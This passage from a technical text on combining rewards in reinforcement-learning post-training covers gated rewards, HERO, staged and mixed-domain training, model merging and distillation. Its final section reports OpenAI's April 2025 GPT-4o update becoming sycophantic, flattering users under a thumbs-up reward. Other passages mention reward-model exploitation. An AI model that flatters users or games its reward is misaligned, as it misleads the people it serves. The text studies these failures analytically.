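Lowering the weight on an easy reward often fails to protect a harder one, as the length experiments showed. A designer can instead give the easy reward only to answers that have already met the harder condition, which makes it a gated reward. If $r_k$ is the easy reward, $r_l$ is the one that matters more and $t$ is a threshold, Liu and colleagues define the gated version as

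$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when $r_l$ reaches the threshold and 0 when it doesn't.

### A gate on four rollouts

Suppose a policy's answer to a mathematics problem earns one point for being correct and one for staying within a length limit. If the length reward is gated on correctness, only correct answers can earn the length point.

| Answer | Correct | Within limit | Total | GRPO's advantage | Gated total | Advantage with the gate |
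|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.22 | 2 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.26 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.78 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.78 |

Without the gate, the short, wrong answer C gets the same advantage as the long, correct answer B. With the gate, B becomes more likely and C less likely. The same numbers could apply to a writing task where the first reward is for following the instructions and the second is for fluency. C would then be a fluent response that ignores the instructions.

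A lower weight on length would also put B above C. But C would still score higher than D, so the policy could increase its reward by shortening its wrong answers. On a problem it can rarely solve, the length reward may be the only one it can reliably earn.

The gate also changes how large a length weight has to be before it discourages useful reasoning. With a plain sum, a short answer earns more on average than a long one when the length weight $w$ exceeds $p_L - p_S$, the long answer's chance of being correct minus the short one's. With the gate, the short answer earns $p_S(1+w)$, so it comes out ahead only when

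$$w > \frac{p_L - p_S}{p_S}$$

If extra reasoning raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, the gate raises the break-even weight from 0.3 to 0.75. If extra reasoning raises the chance from 5% to 35%, the gate raises the break-even weight from 0.3 to 6. The gate therefore gives the most protection on problems that short answers rarely solve.

### A gated length reward in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and a weight of 1 on both rewards. These are the results on AIME 2024:

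| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the gate is the only version in the table that was more accurate than the untrained model. It controlled length less well than GDPO without the gate, but its answers still exceeded the limit far less often than before training. Across all five mathematics tests, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. Adding the gate to GRPO left average accuracy at 68.3% and raised the share of overlong answers from 0.9% to 10.7%.

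The earlier example of 16 rollouts, where one of eight correct answers was too long, helps explain the extra length. The plain length reward gave that answer an advantage of −0.85 under GRPO and −2.78 under GDPO (before batch normalisation). With the gate, these become +0.06 and +0.11, because the long answer now scores better than the eight wrong answers, which get no reward. If all 16 answers were correct, the gate would change nothing and the long answer would get −3.75 under either method. So the pressure to be brief is strongest on problems the policy already solves. This fits with gated GDPO exceeding the limit on only 1.4% of answers to MATH, a much easier test than AIME.

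With a weight of 0.25 on the gated length reward, GRPO averaged 70.6% across the five tests, about the same as GDPO's 70.4% with a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO failed to turn the looser length constraint into meaningful gains in accuracy holds only when both weights are 1. GDPO's advantage here was in controlling length, since 4.9% of its answers were too long, compared with 20.2% of GRPO's.

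Weights also behaved more predictably once the gate was in place. For GRPO on AIME, the share of overlong answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, whereas it had hardly moved without the gate. For GDPO, the share rose less evenly, from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell to 0.75, and then to only 32.8% at 0.25. The longer answers at those lower weights were no more accurate than the answers at a weight of 1.

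For programming, Liu and colleagues used a stricter gate, which gave the length point only to programs that passed every test. A program that passed nine tests out of ten received 0.9 for correctness and nothing for length. On four benchmarks, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than those trained with GRPO, with similar shares of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues report no programming run with an ungated length reward, so these results give little evidence about the gate's effect.

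### Switches, caps and a soft "and"

A threshold can also choose between two rewards. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is an early example. Olaleye and colleagues note that it used a threshold rule instead of a weighted sum to combine separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The simplest rule of this kind uses only the safety score when that score is below the threshold, and only the helpfulness score otherwise.

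A switch doesn't guarantee that safe answers outrank unsafe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.45 for safety gets a reward of 0.45, while a very safe answer that scores 0.2 for helpfulness gets only 0.2. Lowering the threshold reduces the problem because a failing answer's reward can't exceed the threshold. Also, once an answer passes the threshold, making it safer doesn't increase its reward.

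For LongCat-Flash, Bai and colleagues capped the preference score on writing prompts. If the rubric score is below 0.5, the preference score can't exceed it, so a response with a rubric score of 0.3 and a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.3 for each. A response that fails an essential criterion gets 0 for both. The reduction in the length reward on failed tasks works similarly.

With the cap, a failing response still earns more reward as its rubric score rises. If its preference score is above 0.4, raising its rubric score from 0.2 to 0.4 also raises its capped preference score from 0.2 to 0.4. But the total jumps at the threshold. A response with a preference score of 0.9 gets a raw total of 0.98 when its rubric score is 0.49, and 1.40 when its rubric score is 0.50. A small error by the rubric judge can make that difference. Bai and colleagues did not test the caps separately from the rest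 of their method, so LongCat-Flash's results don't show how much the caps helped.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose a smoother method in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which aims to make the trained policy favour answers that are good in every respect at once. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$, where $u$ is the reward. If $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in every respect, the multiplier is that probability raised to the power $1/\beta$.

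To estimate the probability, they call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. For a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, that probability is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If raters judge each quality of a given answer independently, the probability that it is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

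$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

In Wang and colleagues' example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on the first quality and a 99% chance on the second. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both answers. With the transformed rewards, the probabilities of beating the reference on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45, so at $\beta = 1$ training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

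The table compares these rules on two invented answers. P scores 0.3 on the main reward and 0.9 on the secondary one, while Q scores 0.6 and 0.5. All hard thresholds are 0.5, and in the last row the scores are probabilities of being good.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Gate to zero | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Switch | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| LongCat-Flash's cap | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −1.31 | −1.20 |

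Only the plain sum prefers P. Among the rules that prefer Q, the log-sigmoid sum separates the two answers least because it has no threshold at which credit disappears, so an unsafe answer still gains from being more helpful. That gain is limited because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero. For example, an answer with a 1% chance of being acceptable on safety scores −4.6 on the safety term, and raising its chance of being acceptable on helpfulness from 50% to nearly 100% adds only 0.7.

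Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. The harmlessness reference was a generic refusal, and the helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile of scores for the untrained policy's answers to the same prompt. The transformed sum beat the raw sum at every strength of KL penalty, according to a judge model not used in training. Their reward models had only 220 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. With GDPO, the sum would no longer be the logarithm of a joint probability, because GDPO divides each transformed reward by its own standard deviation.

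### HERO: ranking answers within a verifier's classes

A hard gate ignores the secondary scores of all failing answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, kept those scores but restricted their influence. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), divides the answers to a problem into those that a verifier accepts and those that it rejects. A reward model then ranks the answers within each class. Let $s$ be the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest answer in the class gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The reward is

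$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1-\beta + 2\beta s, & \text{if the verifier accepts the answer} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha s, & \text{if the verifier rejects it} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.05 for easily verified problems and 0.1 for the others. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers with reward-model scores of 2 and 6 and rejects two with scores of 1 and 8. With constants of 0.05, the accepted answers get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones get −0.05 and 0.05. The rejected answer with a score of 8 therefore gets a much lower reward than either accepted answer.

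HERO also provides a training signal when the verifier rejects every answer, which a verifier alone can't do. But if GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, $\alpha$ cancels out in such a group, and the reward model alone determines advantages as large as those in any other group. The narrow range limits the reward model's influence only when the group contains both accepted and rejected answers.

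Tao and colleagues also multiply all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that grows with the spread of its reward-model scores. They report that this raised average accuracy on easily verified tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel any factor the whole group shares. If they used that division, the gain is probably due to variation between runs.

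Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems, which were all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or an equal mixture. Answers can be hard to verify because they can be written in several ways, such as equivalent formulas. The tests included four easy-to-verify benchmarks and two hard-to-verify ones, for which GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
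|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | None | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Verifier | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixture | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Verifier | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

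HERO had the best average in every setting, including with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, where it led by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Qwen3-4B-Base did best even on the hard-to-verify tests after training on easily verified problems, which is surprising because the reward model was supposed to help most when the verifier is unreliable. OctoThinker-8B did best on those tests after training on hard-to-verify problems, so the two models differed in which training problems suited HERO.

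The exact margins are uncertain. The tables omit the variation between training runs, and one of the hard tests has only 250 problems with one answer each. The reward-model results for hard and mixed training are also identical on all four easy benchmarks, which is unlikely for separate runs and may be a copying error.

Much of HERO's gain came from ranking the rejected answers. When trained on easily verified problems with only the verifier's reward, the model scored 58.3% on the easy tests and 61.0% on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests. Adding a ranking of only the rejected answers raised these scores to 61.4% and 68.4%, and the full method reached 62.0% and 73.2%. The ranking may help by providing a signal when the verifier rejects every answer, or by giving partial credit to correct answers that it wrongly rejects.

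A more tolerant verifier can address the second problem directly. When Tao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mark answers right or wrong, the model they trained scored 63.3% on the hard tests with mixed training, close to HERO's 64.1%. The gap was larger with easy training, where their model scored 62.5% and HERO scored 66.3%.

Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the verifier and the reward model, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier. The best version scored 58.7% on the easy tests and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, hardly better than the verifier alone. But the reward model's average score could rise from below 5 to above 30 during training, while the verifier's score is at most 1. If they summed the scores without rescaling them, the reward model could have dominated the total even with a weight of 0.1. Normalising the rewards before adding them would have been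 a fairer test of whether HERO's classes are necessary.

### What a gate costs

A gated reward provides little signal while the first condition is rarely met. GRPO can compare a short correct answer with a long correct one only if a group contains at least two correct answers. With 16 rollouts, this happens in about 1% of groups when the policy solves the problem 1% of the time, and in 49% when it solves it 10% of the time. Nothing discourages long wrong answers in the meantime, so a gated length reward may save little computation on the hardest problems. HERO avoids the shortage of signal by relying on the reward model, but this is risky too. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising for most of that time.

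The gate also increases the effect of verifier errors on the reward. If a verifier rejects a short correct answer, a plain sum still gives the answer one point for length, while a gated sum gives it nothing. If the verifier accepts a short wrong answer, that answer earns both points. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones, and a stricter one accepted 10.1% of the correct ones. Their reward model, used as a checker with a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

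Finally, a gate creates correlation between rewards that were originally unrelated. If both are pass/fail, with the first earned in a share $p$ of answers and the gated one in a share $q$, Olaleye and colleagues show that their correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

Suppose half of all answers are correct, 80% are short, and length and correctness are independent. A length reward that counts only for correct answers then goes to 40% of answers, and its correlation with correctness is 0.82. Two rewards that depend on the same condition also become correlated with each other, because both are zero whenever that condition fails.

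Gating changes the balance with any reward outside the gate. Suppose a preference score unrelated to the other two rewards is added, and all three have the same weight after normalisation. Without the gate, each has a correlation of 0.58 with the total. With the gate, the correlation rises to 0.84 for correctness and falls to 0.46 for preference, so a designer who wants preference to keep its influence has to raise its weight. Whitening would remove the correlation between the gated reward and correctness, but with unequal weights it can reverse the gated reward, as it did for format in the GSM8K experiment.

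Gated scores are also harder to interpret during training. If the average gated length reward falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the answers may have become longer, or fewer of them may be correct. Developers can tell which happened by also recording the ungated length score, even if training never uses it.

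## Training objectives in stages or in separate models

Many developers keep some objectives apart instead of training one model on several rewards for the same answer, as they would with a gated reward. They can train on the objectives one after another, or mix prompts from many domains in one run and give each domain its own reward. They can also train a specialist model for each domain and then combine the specialists. Developers still have to decide how much each objective counts, through the order of the stages, the share of prompts from each domain or the way they combine the specialists.

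### DeepSeek-R1 and late preference rewards

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, as outlined in its own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024):

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and language consistency.
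3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which combined the best answers from the stage 2 model with non-reasoning data such as writing.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompt, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of stage 4, to limit exploitation of the helpfulness reward model. The survey gives a different reason for introducing them late: new reasoning skills are fragile, and preference rewards become feasible only after the earlier stages have established those skills.

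The two reasons lead to different advice. If exploitation is the main danger, the developer should limit the number of training steps on the reward model, whenever they occur. If fragile reasoning is the main danger, the order matters too. DeepSeek's falling Codeforces scores support limiting the steps, but they don't test the order.

It is also unclear how much of R1 was trained in sequence. The survey describes stage 3 as fine-tuning the model from stage 2, but according to *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a reader's notes on the published paper, the team went back to the base model for stage 3. If so, the reasoning learned in stage 2 reached the final model only through the answers in the fine-tuning data, and forgetting between those two stages was not an issue.

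### Nemotron-Cascade and early preference rewards

Nvidia used the opposite order. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and then ran five stages of reinforcement learning. They started with a preference reward model and continued with verifiable instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

The published scores cover every training stage, which makes forgetting easy to see. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. ArenaHard measures how highly a judge model rates the answers to difficult user requests, and IFEval measures how well the model follows instructions that a program can check.

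| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | After preferences | After instructions | After mathematics | After programming | After software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

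In each of the last three stages, no score in the table fell by more than 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these small changes to variation between evaluations and to the choice of checkpoint. They used no KL penalty, so a penalty for drift can't explain why the model kept its earlier abilities.

The preference stage lowered IFEval much more, by 20.7 points. The team attributes the drop to overlap between the stage's training prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model that favours qualities at odds with strict instructions. The next stage raised IFEval above its level before preference training, but it also lowered ArenaHard, which never fully recovered. The project's three models finished 2.2 to 4.1 points below the ArenaHard scores they had after preference training.

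Wang and colleagues put the preference stage first because it made answers less verbose and repetitive, which left more of the token limit for useful reasoning. The stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points even though it included no programming prompts. An early version of the recipe put preference training after mathematics and programming, but the team found that starting mathematics training from the preference-trained model gave better results in fewer steps. Swapping the preference and instruction stages gave much worse results.

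Ordering the stages was not enough to protect the earlier objective. When the team used only a verifier in the instruction stage, the policy lost some of what it had learned about quality, since a badly written summary can still meet a word limit. For models that always reason before answering, they therefore used a gated reward in this stage:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{sigmoid}(z_i), & \text{if answer } i \text{ follows every instruction} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

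Here $z_i$ is the preference score after normalisation within the group. An answer of average quality that follows the instructions gets 1.5, and one a standard deviation better gets 1.73. For the model in the table, they used the verifier alone but trained only on answers without a reasoning trace, which seemed less likely to produce poor answers that satisfied the verifier.

Separate stages also let a developer tune the settings for each domain. Wang and colleagues allowed 12,000 tokens per answer for preferences and up to 48,000 for programming. A penalty of −1 for mixing languages worked in mathematics but hurt performance in programming, so they set it to 0 there. Checking one batch of programs took 1,172 seconds at first, and 416 seconds once they ran the checks in parallel with other work. Mathematical answers take far less time to check, but in a mixed batch, training on them would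 have to wait until the programs had been checked.

The team argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the policy trains on its own answers, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the data as long as it earns reward. That seems only partly right, because the policy wrote no answers to the earlier preference prompts during the programming stage, so nothing directly rewarded it for answering them well. The team also suggests that most of its rewards favour similar things, such as accurate answers without padding, which may be a better explanation. They expect more forgetting when rewards sharply conflict, for example when one favours brevity and another detailed steps.

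In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved preference training to after a stage that mixes several domains, and grouped tasks in that stage only if they had similar response formats and were similarly demanding to verify. They also added distillation from the best intermediate model in each domain to recover abilities that had declined during training. The new model scored 82.9 on IFBench, a harder instruction-following test, compared with 71.5 for another Nvidia model built on the same pretrained network. But the two models also differed in their fine-tuning and other training, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of the new order.

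### The seesaw effect

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Rubicon with rewards from more than 10,000 rubrics, on tasks ranging from strict constraints to creative writing. Gains on one type of task came with losses on another, which they call the seesaw effect. To reduce these losses, they trained in stages, with strict constraints first and more open-ended, creative tasks later.

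An outside test suggests that some of the conflict remained. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the released Rubicon model beat its base model on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench. The comparison covers only the finished model, so it can't show whether the losses would have been larger without staged training. The team that ran it also has a competing method.

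Rubicon and DeepSeek-R1 started with requirements that are easier to check and moved to more subjective ones, while the first Nemotron-Cascade did the reverse. The best order probably depends on which ability the next stage would damage and whether a later stage can repair it.

### Apriel-Reasoner's mixture of domains

A developer who mixes domains in one run doesn't have to choose an order for training on them. Each prompt has the reward for its domain, and the share of prompts from each domain acts as that domain's weight, as in the LongCat-Flash run.

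*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics, programming, logical puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Training took about 36 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, or roughly 2,300 GPU hours.

Their first problem was keeping the planned mixture. The system generates answers continuously, and domains with short answers finish sooner. In the first part of training, function calling supplied 20.5% of completed answers instead of the planned 10%, while logical puzzles supplied 5.7% instead of 15%. To correct this, they multiplied each domain's planned share $w_d$ by

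$$\alpha_d = \text{clip}\left(\frac{w_d}{n_d/N},\; 0.1,\; 10\right)$$

where $n_d/N$ is the domain's actual share so far, and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. With those early figures, the rule multiplies the chance of drawing a logical puzzle by 2.6 and that of a function call by 0.5, before rescaling. By step 250, the shares were within 0.03 percentage points of the plan on average. However, the system later discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so the mixture that actually updates the model can still differ.

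Pardinas and colleagues compared three mixtures with the same training settings. Their chosen mixture had 40% mathematics, 25% programming, 15% puzzles and 10% each of instruction following and function calling. The ranges are standard deviations across repeated evaluations. They don't give a standard deviation for MMLU-Pro.

| Training mixture | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
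| None (base model) | 73.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 61.4 |
| Five equal shares | 75.0 ± 5.5 | 67.7 ± 2.1 | 76.1 | 70.5 ± 0.5 |
| Half mathematics, half programming | 75.7 ± 5.2 | 69.1 ± 1.7 | 75.9 | 67.2 ± 1.1 |
| Chosen mixture | 78.3 ± 2.8 | 69.8 ± 2.4 | 77.3 | 70.8 ± 1.5 |

The chosen mixture scored highest on all four tests, but most of the gaps are small enough to be noise. The clearest difference is in programming, where the model trained on 50% programming prompts did worse on LiveCodeBench than the models trained on 20% or 25%, so training on other domains apparently helped.

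None of these tests directly measures instruction following, logical puzzle solving or function calling, so the ablation can't show what a developer loses by leaving those domains out, or how much training on one of them worsens performance on another. All five training rewards rose during the main run, but as Pardinas and colleagues point out, they might have risen further in separate specialist models.

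### Merging the weights of specialists

Specialists let a developer postpone the choice of trade-off until after training. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues trained one copy of a model on each reward, starting from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

Changing the coefficients $\lambda_k$ gives a new trade-off without more training. If training has changed the parameters only slightly, each reward is roughly linear in the change, so the merged model's gain on a reward is the weighted average of the specialists' gains. The approximation can fail when the specialists' parameters are far apart.

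Averaging the parameters of five specialists equally keeps only about a fifth of a gain that one specialist made alone. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. On IFBench, the merged model scored 40.8, below the specialists' average of 44.0 and well below the instruction specialist's 59.5. On AIME 2025, where all five specialists had improved, the merged model scored 64.4, above their average of 59.4.

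Other ways of merging avoid this dilution. Task arithmetic sums the specialists' changes, scales the sum by a factor that can be larger than in an average, and adds the result to the starting model. TIES-merging removes small changes and, where specialists moved a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in one chosen direction. The table compares these results with those from a single run on mixed prompts and from distillation. BFCL v3 tests tool use.

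| Model | GPU hours | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench | BFCL v3 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Specialist in the tested domain | 15,779 for all five | 70.4 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 | – |
| Specialists, equal average | 15,779 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 40.8 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Specialists, task arithmetic | 15,779 | 76.6 | 52.6 | 61.6 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
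| Specialists, TIES-merging | 15,779 | 74.7 | 57.7 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| Specialists, distilled | 17,230 | 74.5 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| One run on mixed prompts | 10,051 | 73.4 | 56.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |

Task arithmetic had the best IFBench score in the table but lost almost all of the programming specialist's gain. TIES-merging kept most of that gain but did worse on IFBench. Merging needs no training, so a developer can try many merges with little compute, but choosing the best one on the same benchmarks used to report results makes it look better than it is.

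### Distilling several specialists into one model

Several teams in 2026 combined specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer freezes the specialists and trains a student on its own answers. For each prompt $x$, the specialist for that domain, $\pi_{k(x)}$, computes the probabilities that it would give to the next token at every point in the student's answer. Training minimises the KL divergence between student and specialist:

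$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A version that needs less compute compares the two models' probabilities only for the token the student chose. If the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 10%, the signal is $\log(0.1/0.5)$, or −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. Unlike GRPO, distillation gives every token its own signal, and it needs no verifier or reward model at this stage.

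Teams give different reasons for training separate models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) argues that a mixed run has to reconcile competing updates, while the result of training in sequence may depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with medical specialists, reports difficulty getting good results in all domains from joint reinforcement learning. Neither report supports its reason with a comparison at equal compute.

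The procedure works at very different scales. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student that learns from seven specialists. The student trains on 512 of its own answers per step, one per prompt, and the loss uses only the chosen token's probability. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, and a loss computed over the whole vocabulary. Adding specialists doesn't increase the computation per batch, because each answer goes to one specialist, but it does increase the memory needed. The Solar team therefore keeps the specialists in ordinary memory and loads one at a time onto the processors.

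The Solar team did not use a task reward, which might have let the student surpass the specialists. A student can still beat a specialist in its own domain if what it learns from the other domains helps. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the distilled model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests, lost on two and tied on one.

Distillation works less well when the student is unlikely to generate the outputs the specialist prefers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures the overlap between the student's and the specialist's most likely next tokens, and treats low overlap as a sign that the student will learn less easily from the feedback. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) gives the student a better starting point by merging the specialists' parameters before distillation.

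Another option is to fine-tune the student on successful answers written by the specialists. As *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains, this avoids generating student answers during training, which takes a lot of resources for agents that act in a live environment. But the student never gets feedback on situations caused by its own mistakes. In *To Mix or To Merge*, this method averaged 60.5, compared with 61.6 for training on the student's own answers.

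Unequal scales also remain a problem. In experiments with three sizes of Qwen3.5, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that ordinary distillation from several specialists did no better than distillation from the best single specialist. The feedback on instruction following was several times more spread out than the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its spread helped, mainly by reducing the influence of instruction following. Fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well, just as fixed normalisation did in the translation experiments with GRPO.

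### Comparisons at equal compute

In the main comparison in *To Mix or To Merge*, the run on mixed prompts averaged 61.2 and used 58% as many GPU hours as training and distilling the specialists, which averaged 61.6. Distillation took only 8% of the specialist route's GPU hours, so a developer who already has the specialists needs much less compute to distil them than to train on mixed prompts.

In a second comparison, the team cut each specialist's training from 400 steps to 200, so that all five together had as many steps as the mixed run. The merged specialists then averaged 57.0, against 61.2 for the mixed run. The team calls this a similar budget, but the compute per step differs between domains. If each specialist's GPU hours are proportional to its steps, the specialists took about 7,900 GPU hours, or 9,300 with distillation, against 10,051 for the mixed run. The mixed run probably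 still had an advantage, but part of the 4.2-point gap may come from its extra compute.

Mixing domains also caused some interference that doesn't show in the averages. According to the published scores for the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 and worse on 9, although the accompanying text gives 16 and 11. The success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another.

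The mixed model was also much worse at judging its own reasoning when the final answer was hidden. It scored 58.1, compared with 81.0 for the distilled model and 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning. The team interprets this as interference between domains, but the test counted any verdict its program couldn't parse as negative, so some of the drop may come from badly formatted verdicts.

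*To Mix or To Merge* doesn't test training in sequence, and Pardinas and colleagues leave it to future work. Their closest evidence is a comparison of Apriel-Reasoner with the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade, with both limited to 32,000 tokens per answer. Apriel-Reasoner scored 78.3% on AIME 2025 and Nemotron-Cascade 76.0%. On LiveCodeBench, they scored 70.8% and 70.7%. Apriel-Reasoner used about 40% fewer tokens on AIME and less than half as many on LiveCodeBench. But it was trained with a length penalty to shorten its answers, and the two models also differ in their base model and training data, so the comparison can't show whether mixing is better than training in sequence.

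None of these studies compares all three approaches from the same starting model with the same prompts and GPU hours. Such a comparison would also need to try several orders for the sequence and several mixtures for the joint run, since a poor choice of either could decide the result.

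## Evidence on helpfulness against safety and accuracy

Most studies of this question train a model on one objective, such as safety or a warm tone, and measure how its other abilities change. They show what a developer can lose by leaving an objective out of training, but not how much of that loss would remain if every objective had its own reward, because the loss can come either from forgetting or from a real conflict between objectives. There is less evidence from training on several rewards at once, and the best-known case is a commercial product.

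### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of the chatbot's memory and of recent data. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. Changes that each look beneficial alone can make a model sycophantic when combined.

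As an example with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

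This matches OpenAI's early assessment that the combined changes weakened its primary reward. But the company published neither the weights nor an ablation (an experiment that removes one change at a time), so outsiders can't tell whether the ratings reward alone would have caused the problem. OpenAI also saw that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

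The tests before launch missed the problem partly because none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Results from offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it, but those tests shared much of the ratings reward's bias. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called the launch the wrong decision.

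OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to add tests for sycophancy. Its list of improvements covers testing, launch decisions and communication, but not how it chooses or weights rewards.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness before 2025

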